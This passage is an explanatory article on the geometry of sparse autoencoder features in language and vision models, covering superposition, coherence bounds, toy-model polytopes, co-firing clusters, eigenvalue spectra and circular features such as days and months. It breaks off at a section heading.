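# The Geometry of Sparse Autoencoder Features: What It Shows About Data and About the Limits of Dictionary Methods

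## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does its geometry consist of?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few vectors from a long list it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, adopted SAEs because many of these vectors correspond to things a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Feature geometry refers to the angles between the vectors, which vectors are used together, and the shapes of the activity they describe.

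A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the activation passed from layer to layer has 2,304 entries, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. The activations from a large body of text form a cloud of points in that space. Interpretability researchers want to know which directions in the space are meaningful.

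### Why single neurons often looked uninterpretable

Inside each layer, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and the coordinates at that step are its neurons. This gives concepts some reason to line up with the coordinate axes, and sometimes they do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites neurons in a vision network that detect curves. The list that passes between layers has no such step. In principle, one could rotate its whole space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the model's behavior, so concepts have no particular reason to line up with its axes.

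Even among proper neurons, many look like a jumble. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in a vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The observation is older than SAEs. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* goes back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, and also cites Geva and colleagues, who in 2020 counted 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron, on average, in a small language model. (Neurons have lately found defenders again: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,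 find them as sparse a basis as SAEs, and Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, find small groups of neurons that recur across prompts.)

### The autoencoder, step by step

An SAE gives up on the axes and learns directions of its own. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the baseline version in two lines. For an activation x, and with the letters changed slightly:

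z = ReLU(U(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Wz + b

The top line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b from the input, takes the dot product of the result with each row of the matrix U, and adds a constant to each product. ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The resulting vector, z, is called the code, and most of its entries are zero. A latent is one entry of the code, together with the row of U used to compute it and the column of W that it adds to the output.

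The decoder, on the bottom line, computes the sum x̂ = b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Because the decoder has no nonlinearity, an active latent can only move the reconstruction along one fixed line, by an amount proportional to its value.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small on average over many activations:

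loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The other is a penalty equal to the sum of the latent values, weighted by λ. A dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions could reconstruct each activation in infinitely many ways, most of them using thousands of latents at once, and the penalty favours the ways that use few. But halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains that the usual remedy is to fix the length of every decoder direction at one. The directions can then differ only in where they point, so nearly everything written about their geometry concerns angles.

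Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, study a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its L0, the average number of latents active per token, is 41. For each token, the SAE therefore turns 2,304 numbers, nearly all of them nonzero, into a list about seven times as long in which about 41 entries are nonzero on average. Gao and colleagues trained a much bigger dictionary, with 16 million latents, on activations from GPT-4.

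An SAE can find features that someone examining neurons one at a time would miss. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron picks out Arabic script in this way. The latent's direction has a noticeable component along 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

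The penalty has a cost, which a one-line calculation brings out. Suppose an activation is exactly t times one decoder direction. With that latent at value z, the loss is (t − z)² + λz, and the minimum lies at z = t − λ/2. Every active latent therefore comes out too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Much of the later work on SAE design replaces the ReLU, the penalty, or both. The variants that matter most for the geometry are these:

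- The ReLU SAE is the version above, with its penalty on the sum of latent values.
- The TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each activation and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty and anyone can set L0 directly.
- The BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), spends the same budget across a whole batch, so that some activations use more latents than others; after training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a single global threshold replaces the ranking.
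- The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, outputs zero below it and the unaltered value above it, and trains L0 itself instead of a stand-in.
- The Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of one dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents that come after it.

Training a full set of SAEs for a modern model is expensive, so *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) was important for outside researchers. It published JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

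The encoder is just a matrix and a ReLU. Finding the sparsest combination of dictionary directions that rebuilds a given vector is a well-studied problem, and much stronger solvers exist. Bricken and colleagues give two reasons for using a simple autoencoder instead. It can be trained on billions of examples, and a stronger solver might recover information that the network itself cannot use, since the network's own layers are little more than matrices and simple nonlinearities.

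### Features as directions

The decoder adds up directions, so an SAE can describe a network accurately only if the network stores its concepts in roughly that form. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks do store concepts this way. Li and colleagues break the case for SAEs into four assumptions: the network computes many features of its input; each feature has one direction; the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature; and only a few features are active at a time. Their version of the hypothesis consists of the last three.

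Here "feature" means a property that the network represents, and "latent" means an SAE's estimate of one. The two words are often used interchangeably, which causes much confusion because an SAE returns a dictionary whether or not the assumptions hold. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and note that Gemma Scope was released with a warning against taking 30 million latents as proof of 30 million features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

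The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis is that later layers can easily read concepts stored as directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a dot product and then applies a nonlinearity. If a concept lies along a direction, that neuron can detect it in one step. If the activation encodes the concept in a more complicated way, the network needs extra layers to extract it. Elhage and colleagues conclude that nonlinear formats are generally inefficient for a network. Their argument applies only to how the activation represents a feature. The feature itself, such as "this text is in Arabic", may be a very complicated function of the input.

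In a 2025 review of the field's open problems, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong form, in which every concept is. Counterexamples to the strong form include days of the week and months, whose representations form circles in some models.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for exactly 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a readout along one direction also picks up a little of the others. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. It is workable when features are sparse, because two overlapping features interfere only when at least one of them is active, which seldom happens if both are rare.

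Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along two neuron axes, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the feature directions are still at right angles and do not interfere. Bricken and colleagues give another example, a network with one neuron that either fires or does not, and four mutually exclusive contexts that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, so training can favor a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained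 model comes from superposition and how much from causes like these.

The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features in a plane. Their directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If feature 1 fires alone with strength t, the activation is tw₁, and its dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the correct readout of t, 0, 0. By symmetry, the same holds for the other two features. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error, provided that only one fires at a time.

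If two features fire together, each with strength t, the readouts are t/2, t/2 and −t, so after the ReLU both active features appear at half their true strength. If all three fire with strength t, the activation is t(w₁ + w₂ + w₃), which is zero. No decoder can recover the features in this case, because the activation is the same as when none of them fire. If each feature is present in one input in a hundred, independently of the others, all three coincide in about one input in a million. The arrangement is worthwhile for features this rare, but it would be useless for features that are usually present.

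The ReLU matters here, as an even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two features share one dimension, one pointing up and the other down. If each is on with probability p, a ReLU readout leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, or about 1% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout leaves half of the variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

### How close to perpendicular can directions be?

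The dot product of two vectors of length one is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two of its directions. In the three-spoked example, the coherence is ½.

There is a floor under coherence, the Welch bound, named after a paper from 1974. For d unit directions in m dimensions, with d greater than m, the coherence is at least

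√[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))].

The proof uses a table of the dot products of all pairs of vectors, with d rows and d columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to d. Because the vectors have m dimensions, the table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which also sum to d. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues each equal d/m, giving d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m, spread over d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries. The average squared overlap is therefore at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

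For three directions in a plane, the formula gives ½, so no arrangement can improve on the 120-degree one. Real dictionaries are much larger. The experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, start with 16,384 latents for the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B. For a dictionary of that size, the bound is about 0.019, an angle of nearly 89 degrees.

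That is a very low lower bound, and random directions come close to it. Directions drawn at random in m dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√m, which is about 0.021 for 2,304 dimensions. On average, a random dictionary is therefore within 10% of the best possible value. Some pairs are bound to be closer together, because 16,384 directions make 134 million pairs, but even the largest overlap should be only about 0.12, which is about seven degrees short of a right angle.

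Small overlaps can still add up. If 41 latents fire at strength one and each overlaps an inactive latent's direction by 0.019 with the same sign, the readout along that direction is about 0.8, nearly as large as if the latent were active. With random signs and the typical random overlap, the readout is closer to 0.13, which a modest threshold removes. Sparsity limits how many overlaps are added together, and in high dimensions they mostly cancel.

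If features were independent and the only pressure on their directions was to keep interference low, all the directions would be nearly perpendicular, and which features were closest together would mean nothing. The direction nearest to Arabic script could belong to any other feature, such as one for parenthesis-matching. Neither chance nor good packing would produce a cosine similarity of 0.5 between two latents in a dictionary of this size, so a similarity that high needs another explanation.

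### What the toy models found

The bound limits what is possible but doesn't determine what a network learns in training. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial features, varied how often each was zero, and trained the networks to compress the features through a narrow linear layer and recover them with a ReLU. With five dense features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features, each on its own axis. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

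In larger versions, with 400 features in 30 dimensions, the features formed several regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues sorted these by the fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. The fractions clustered at 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons, and 3/8 for a solid called the square antiprism. Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, which concerns how mutually repelling points settle on a sphere.

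These polytopes are now mostly of historical interest. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly a quirk of their setup, and Shi and colleagues report that a different training objective favours one large shared block, whereas the ReLU model forms many small figures. A less famous finding by Elhage and colleagues has held up better. When features in the artificial data tended to occur together, the network put them at right angles if it had room and side by side if it didn't. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. So even in the original theory of packing, co-occurrence in the data could bring feature directions closer together.

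In real dictionaries, related latents cluster together. Bricken and colleagues, and others after them, saw this in two-dimensional maps of their latents. Li and colleagues contrasted this with the nearly perpendicular arrangement that the toy models had led people to expect.

### Three things called geometry

The word covers three different objects here, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

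The geometry of a sparse autoencoder most often means the directions of its decoder vectors. These vectors are weights, fixed once training ends, so anyone can compute their cosine similarities without running the model.

Geometry can also mean which latents fire together. Measuring this requires a body of text and the codes that the SAE assigns to it. Replacing all the decoder directions with random vectors would not change the pattern of firing. The result depends on how wide a window counts as "together". Li and colleagues count two latents as co-occurring if both fire within the same block of 256 tokens, which picks up latents that share a subject or a kind of document, even if they never fire on the same word. From these counts they compute the phi coefficient, a correlation for binary variables, and other measures.

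The last part of the geometry is the shape that one concept's activations form. We can see this shape without an SAE by giving the model inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the day of the week, and looking at where the activations land. If the concept is a single direction that varies only in strength, the activations lie along a straight ray. A dictionary needs several latents to cover any other manifold, such as a circle.

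Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to another. In the toy models, two features that always occur together can have directions exactly 90 degrees apart, which gives them a cosine similarity of zero. A map of directions would not show this connection.

### Three places the structure could come from

A cluster or ring of directions may reflect the data, since some things occur together in text and weekdays repeat in a cycle. It may instead come from the network, for example because its layers are too narrow to keep everything separate, or because of accidents in training. Shi and colleagues describe models in which random starting weights leave several features sharing one neuron even though there was room for each to have its own.

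The autoencoder itself is a third possible source of the geometry, and the easiest to overlook. Dorrell asks whether an SAE's strange behaviour reflects something interesting in the network or a distortion from the tool. Part of his answer is that any optimal dictionary, whatever the data, must satisfy a condition relating the angles between directions to how their latents fire. For example, two latents that are never off at the same time cannot keep closely aligned directions, because merging them would lower the loss. The training objective therefore creates some agreement between how the directions are arranged and how the latents fire. Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case. An infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole space, but its dictionary would have no structure worth studying.

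An SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents might in theory reflect patterns in the text that the network represents but never uses, as Bricken and colleagues recognised. Finding out whether the network uses a latent takes an intervention. They set the Arabic latent to zero during the computation, and the model's predictions for Arabic characters got worse. The SAE was not trained on those predictions, so this is independent evidence that the network uses the latent's direction.

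The position of a feature's direction relative to its neighbours could come from the training text, the network or the autoencoder. To tell which, researchers have to change one and keep the other two fixed, for example by training a second autoencoder on the same activations or a second network on the same text. If a cluster disappears with a new autoencoder, it was never in the network, or at least not in a form that dictionary methods can reliably find.

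## What shapes appear in the cloud of learned directions?

Bricken and colleagues noticed the first shape in their 2023 map, where related latents formed neighbourhoods. In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and mapped it in the same way. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) recount in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that these maps had neighbourhoods for biology and for conflict, and that some neighbourhoods contained others. For instance, a cluster for disease contained groups for particular diseases such as flu.

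Both maps were made with UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and mostly keeps near neighbours close together. It preserves long distances much less well, and it can show gaps between groups that actually merge gradually. These maps are therefore good evidence that a latent is related to its closest neighbours, but poor evidence about the shape of the whole cloud.

Li and colleagues tried to replace the maps with measurements. They studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B at three scales, which they called atom, brain and galaxy. Some of their results are much stronger than others, and the best-known picture, of countries and their capitals, does not show directions from a dictionary.

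### Parallelograms

The small-scale search starts from an old observation about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language software assigned to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lies near the vector for "queen". The step from man to woman is therefore roughly the same as the step from king to queen, and the four points form an approximate parallelogram. In general, points a, b, c and d do this when b − a ≈ d − c. If the two steps are parallel but differ in length, the figure is a trapezoid. Li and colleagues give the example of Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, where the shared direction is the step from a country to its capital.

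They looked for parallelograms and trapezoids by computing the differences between pairs of decoder directions and grouping similar differences with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Two differences in a tight group would form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if they had first scaled all the differences to the same length. This search found mostly noise.

To find out why, they studied the model's own activations instead of the dictionary, using pairs of related words from an existing dataset. They chose an early layer, where many latents respond to a single token and so lie close to that token's activation. Here too the figures were far from parallelograms, partly because of word length. At layer 0, the main axis of variation among the differences between paired words tracked how much longer one word's last token was than the other's.

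For example, suppose that going from a country to its capital moves the activation 5 units along one axis, and that each extra letter moves it 1 unit along another. Vienna has one letter fewer than Austria, so that step is (5, −1). Bern has seven fewer than Switzerland, so that step is (5, −7). The cosine similarity of the two steps is only 0.73, even though they move the same distance along the capital axis. Removing the length axis raises the similarity to 1.

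Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which finds axes along which the averages of labelled groups are far apart relative to the scatter within each group. When they projected the differences onto these axes, the differences formed tight clusters, one for each relation, and the country-to-capital trapezoid appeared.

The clean figure therefore shows early-layer activations after a projection, not the decoder directions. The method also starts with labels for which relation each word pair belongs to. If there are fewer word pairs than dimensions, some projection will separate even arbitrarily labeled groups. Fitting the projection on some pairs and testing it on others would check for this, but Li and colleagues describe no such test. Their explanation of why the raw search failed is plausible, but it leaves open whether a dictionary contains many parallelograms.

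### Latents that fire together

The middle-scale result does concern the dictionary and is the strongest of the three. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through the model and recorded which latents in the 16,000-latent dictionary for layer 12 fired in each 256-token block. They counted a latent as firing only when its value exceeded 1. They used at most four blocks from each document, so the record covers up to 200,000 blocks.

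Raw counts of shared blocks would mostly reflect how common the latents are. The phi coefficient corrects for this, and four counts are enough to compute it. Here are invented counts for two latents, A and B:

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| A silent | 1,000 | 197,000 | 198,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

Multiply the two counts where the latents agree, subtract the product of the two where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four marginal totals:

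φ = (1,000 × 197,000 − 1,000 × 1,000) / √(2,000 × 198,000 × 2,000 × 198,000) ≈ 0.49

If A and B were independent, they would share 20 blocks instead of 1,000, and φ would be zero. A cruder measure, the fraction of blocks in which the latents agree, differs little between the two cases. It is 0.99 for the pair in the table and 0.98 for the independent pair, because both latents are inactive in nearly all blocks.

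Phi can also understate how closely two latents are related when one fires much more often than the other. Suppose A fires in 20,000 blocks, and B fires in 2,000 of those blocks and no others. B is then a special case of A, as flu is of disease, but φ is only 0.30. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared blocks by the count for the rarer latent, would be 1. Because phi favours pairs of similar frequency, groups based on it will tend to contain latents of about the same generality.

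Li and colleagues used these scores, and no information about direction, to divide the latents into groups they call lobes. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, including chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. The lobes occupied different regions on a two-dimensional map of the decoder directions. All five measures of co-occurrence that Li and colleagues tried recovered the code lobe, and phi gave the best match with the directions.

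They then tested in two ways whether the match could be an accident. First, they clustered the latents again, this time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how well these clusters agreed with the lobes. They used adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 954 standard deviations above the scores for shuffled labels. Second, they trained a simple linear classifier on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

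Both baselines destroy any relation between where a latent points and when it fires. Beating them by this much rules out coincidence, even allowing for the choice of the best of five measures. But the number of standard deviations depends on both the strength of the effect and the amount of data, so it doesn't by itself measure how strong the relation is. In the simplest case, with two equal groups on each side and 16,384 latents, shuffling changes the score by only about 0.00006, and 954 times this is 0.06. Two groupings with that score agree on about 64% of the latents, compared with 50% by chance. With more groups, the same number of standard deviations would mean closer agreement.

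The shuffled-label and random-vector baselines also cannot show whether the autoencoder creates a relation or inherits it from the network, because neither baseline has been through training.

### Does the autoencoder guarantee the match?

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that even in an SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly, the similarity of two latents' decoder directions need not match the similarity of their firing. Two latents can share a direction and never fire together, for instance by dividing the inputs between them, or they can be at right angles and always fire together.

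Training, however, also has to reach a low loss, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose that two perpendicular latents always fire together, each with value z. Under the original penalty on latent values, their combined penalty is 2z. A single latent pointing midway between them would rebuild the same vector with a value of √2z, or about 1.41z, and the other latent could then represent something else. The Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained with a penalty on L0 instead, the number of active latents, which would fall from two to one. So training discourages at least one of the combinations that Suvorikova and colleagues show to be possible, consistent with the condition Dorrell derived for optimal dictionaries.

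This pressure acts on latents that fire on the same token. Using 256-token blocks does not exclude them, because two latents that always fire on the same token also co-occur in every block where they appear. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which counts co-occurrence within whole documents, reports that some pairs score highly mostly because they fire on the same token or on consecutive ones. If one removed those pairs and repeated the test, any effect that remained would be much harder to attribute to the loss function.

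The loss function may not be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also computed phi between each latent and its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. These pairs had higher phi than randomly chosen pairs, but the difference was smaller at layer 0 than at layer 12. Something that varies with depth in the network affects the match, but each layer has its own autoencoder, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the autoencoder.

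### A cloud with a few long axes

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated each decoder direction as a point and examined the shape of the whole cloud. They computed the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix, which give its variance along each of its axes, from widest to narrowest. If the latents pointed equally in all directions, the eigenvalues would be nearly equal.

Random points drawn from a perfectly round distribution form a cloud that is only nearly round, because the sample is finite. The Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory gives the expected spread of the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix. For 16,384 random points in 2,304 dimensions, the eigenvalues should run from about 0.39 to 1.89 times their average, and the largest should exceed the hundredth-largest by only about a tenth.

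The real spectrum falls much faster. Li and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to k raised to a negative exponent. This exponent is the spectrum's slope on a log-log plot. At layer 12 the slope is −0.47, so the largest eigenvalue is almost nine times the hundredth. At layers 0 and 24 the slopes are −0.24 and −0.25, and the ratio is about three. Li and colleagues call the shape a "fractal cucumber" because its width keeps shrinking from one axis to the next.

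The cloud is definitely not round, but the power law is a less certain description of its shape. The fit uses only the 100 largest eigenvalues, which span less than a factor of ten even at layer 12, and many other curves would look about as straight over that range. Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer axes.

Li and colleagues found that the spectrum of the decoder directions falls more steeply than that of the activations, so the cloud does not simply copy the activations' shape. It could have inherited that shape, because an SAE is penalized for squared error and should therefore place more latents where the activations vary most. Li and colleagues leave the cause of the difference to further work.

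Li and colleagues' claim about clustering is harder to use because it conflicts with their definition of clustering entropy. They define it as the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, minus the entropy of the actual cloud. A Gaussian has the most entropy possible for a given covariance, so the difference is zero for a Gaussian cloud and grows as the points gather into clumps. They write that the cloud is strongly clustered in the middle layers and that this agrees with the *reduced* clustering entropy there, but by their definition, reduced clustering entropy would mean less clustering.

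The figure's caption repeats the wording, so it does not settle which quantity is plotted. If it is the plain entropy of the cloud, the conclusion stands and only the label is wrong, but if it is the difference defined in the paper, the conclusion is backwards. The printed formula for the Gaussian entropy also lacks a factor of ½ in front of the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. If the calculation had the same error, the result would partly measure the volume of the cloud, which also varies from layer to layer. Until someone recomputes the result, this part of the work supports no conclusion about which layers are the most clustered, though the slopes do not depend on this calculation.

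### Other models

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) comes closest to a second look at the larger scales. It analyses a dictionary of 32,000 latents for DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels. The dictionary's eigenvalue spectrum also falls much faster than that of random directions. Most pairs of latents are close to perpendicular, but a noticeable minority form tight clusters, and a few pairs point in almost exactly opposite directions and have opposite meanings, such as left and right or white and black.

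The two studies seem to disagree about co-firing. *Into the Rabbit Hull* tabulates how often each pair of DINOv2 latents fires together and concludes that the latents co-activate without forming clear clusters. The table's eigenvalues decline smoothly, whereas separate modules would produce a few dominant eigenvalues followed by a gap.

Both findings can be true. Spectral clustering, the method used to find the lobes, returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not there are natural boundaries between them. Li and colleagues showed that latents which fire together also tend to point in similar directions, which can be true even if the cloud varies continuously from one subject to another. The word "lobe" suggests a border, but there is no evidence of one. The studies also counted different units, blocks of text in one and individual image tokens in the other.

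At a smaller scale, other language models also have neighbourhoods of similar directions, but fairly loose ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured how similar each latent's direction is to that of its nearest neighbour. The similarities were far higher than for random directions, though few were extreme. In Inception-v1, an older vision model, a meaningful fraction of latents had a near-duplicate. For GPT-2, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that latents with similar directions also activated in similar patterns. However, it compared latents from two dictionaries of different sizes, so many of its closest pairs may be one latent that both dictionaries learned.

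Some neighbourhoods may also occupy fewer dimensions than they could. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) took clusters of decoder directions from published dictionaries and counted how many dimensions capture 80% of the variance in each. The median cluster had 2.18 times as many members as dimensions in GPT-2, and 1.67 times as many in Mistral 7B. Even if all the members of a cluster were equally far from one another, which is as spread out as a cluster can be, the same procedure would give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5. The GPT-2 ratio is well above this range, but the Mistral ratio is only slightly above it. A cluster of similar directions also does not necessarily contain all the latents that cover one curved shape, because opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

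Lan and colleagues compared the arrangement of latents across models. They paired latents from two dictionaries by how similarly they fired on the same tokens, then discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or padding or had no top token in common, which left about a fifth of the pairs. For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, a measure that largely ignores rotation and stretching gave a similarity of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. The rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise distances was much lower, at 0.195, against almost zero for random pairings. Most groups of latents on one theme, such as emotions or the calendar, also matched far better than chance. So the latents two models share can have a similar broad layout in both, even when the distances between them differ considerably. The high scores apply only to the latents that survived the filtering.

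### Does superposition explain the shapes?

Superposition explains why feature directions overlap, but not why some pairs overlap more than others. In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel of Apollo Research uses this gap to make an argument about what it means to understand an activation space.

Mendel argues that superposition is not the full story of how features are arranged. Suppose SAEs worked perfectly, and one researcher gave another a list of all the features with an exact description of when each one fires. The second researcher could build a copy of the activation space by choosing any set of nearly perpendicular directions. If superposition were the full story, this copy would be as good as the original, but it would lose structure that the network can use. For example, some models place the days of the week in order around a circle.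 In the copy, Tuesday would be no closer to Wednesday than to a feature for closing brackets, and a network would have less to compute with. Sending the decoder matrix too would repair the copy but explain nothing, because the matrix is another large table of weights that nobody understands.

Mendel also treats the maps of latents as evidence for his view. If the descriptions contained everything important, a map of the directions should look like noise, but people can explore these maps for hours. He thinks a general theory of how features are arranged might supplement superposition or replace it. If it replaced superposition, SAEs would work because the activation space has meaningful distances, and any such space contains clusters for an SAE to find. He also allows for a worse outcome, in which there is no general theory and every circle and tetrahedron needs a separate explanation.

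It is unclear how common the striking shapes are. The search that found the circles of days and months covered about 2,000 clusters of latents in Mistral 7B, and only those two looked clearly interesting. But Mendel's argument requires only that the angles between directions carry information, and the measurements by Li and colleagues support that.

The best reply starts from a concession Mendel makes in passing, that a defender of superposition might specify the correlations between features and treat everything else about the directions as random. A later reviewer of the essay agreed with most of it but objected that this concedes the argument, because the correlations already contain all the interesting parts. If "correlations" means the cosine similarities between directions, geometry supports the objection. A complete table of cosine similarities fixes a set of unit vectors except for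 a rotation or reflection of the whole space, so it would already contain the circle of weekdays.

This leaves the question of where the table comes from. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) propose that it comes from which features occur together. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, the signal that leaks from one to the other is usually correct. The original toy models treated such interference as noise. To test this, Prieto and colleagues took the kind of ReLU autoencoder used in the toy models and trained it on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When they compressed the lists into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle.

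Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that correlations between features distort the regular polytopes found in toy models, and that two correlated features sometimes merge into one. They added that they were far from a comprehensive theory of such cases.

The evidence is against superposition if the term means that the leftover angles are arbitrary. If it means only that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, superposition is compatible with the clusters and at least some of the circles, but predicting them also requires information about which features occur together. Prieto and colleagues demonstrated this in a model of word lists, which is very different from a language model. They also describe circles that their account does not cover, in networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. These networks arrange numbers in a circle even though no two numbers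 in the training data are correlated. Prieto and colleagues attribute those circles to the calculation itself, which uses the sine and cosine of an angle, and such a circle would exist even in a network with more than enough dimensions for its features.

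## When does a concept occupy a curve instead of a single direction?

If a plot shows the months in a ring, the network may have one feature for the month or twelve features whose directions happen to lie in a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that separates the two cases. Under this definition, a feature maps each input on which it is active to a point in a space of one or more dimensions. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two groups that are either independent or mutually exclusive; otherwise it is irreducible. For example, the latitude and longitude of place names might be independent, and breeds of dog would be mutually exclusive if each breed had its own direction.

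A circle is irreducible because no rotation of the axes makes its two coordinates independent. The coordinates cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated, but sin θ must be 0 whenever cos θ is 1, and rotating the circle leaves it unchanged. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud can always be split into independent coordinates by lining up the axes with its long and short directions.

Real activations satisfy such definitions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information, across all rotations, that one coordinate gives about the other, and it is zero when the parts are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. That share is at least half for two mutually exclusive features that fire equally often, but at most about 22% for points spread evenly around a circle.

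The definition, read literally, would exclude the weekdays if their activations were exactly seven points, because a line through any two of those points counts as a lower-dimensional piece. Whether the weekdays form one feature therefore depends partly on which activations, if any, lie between the points.

### Circles of days and months

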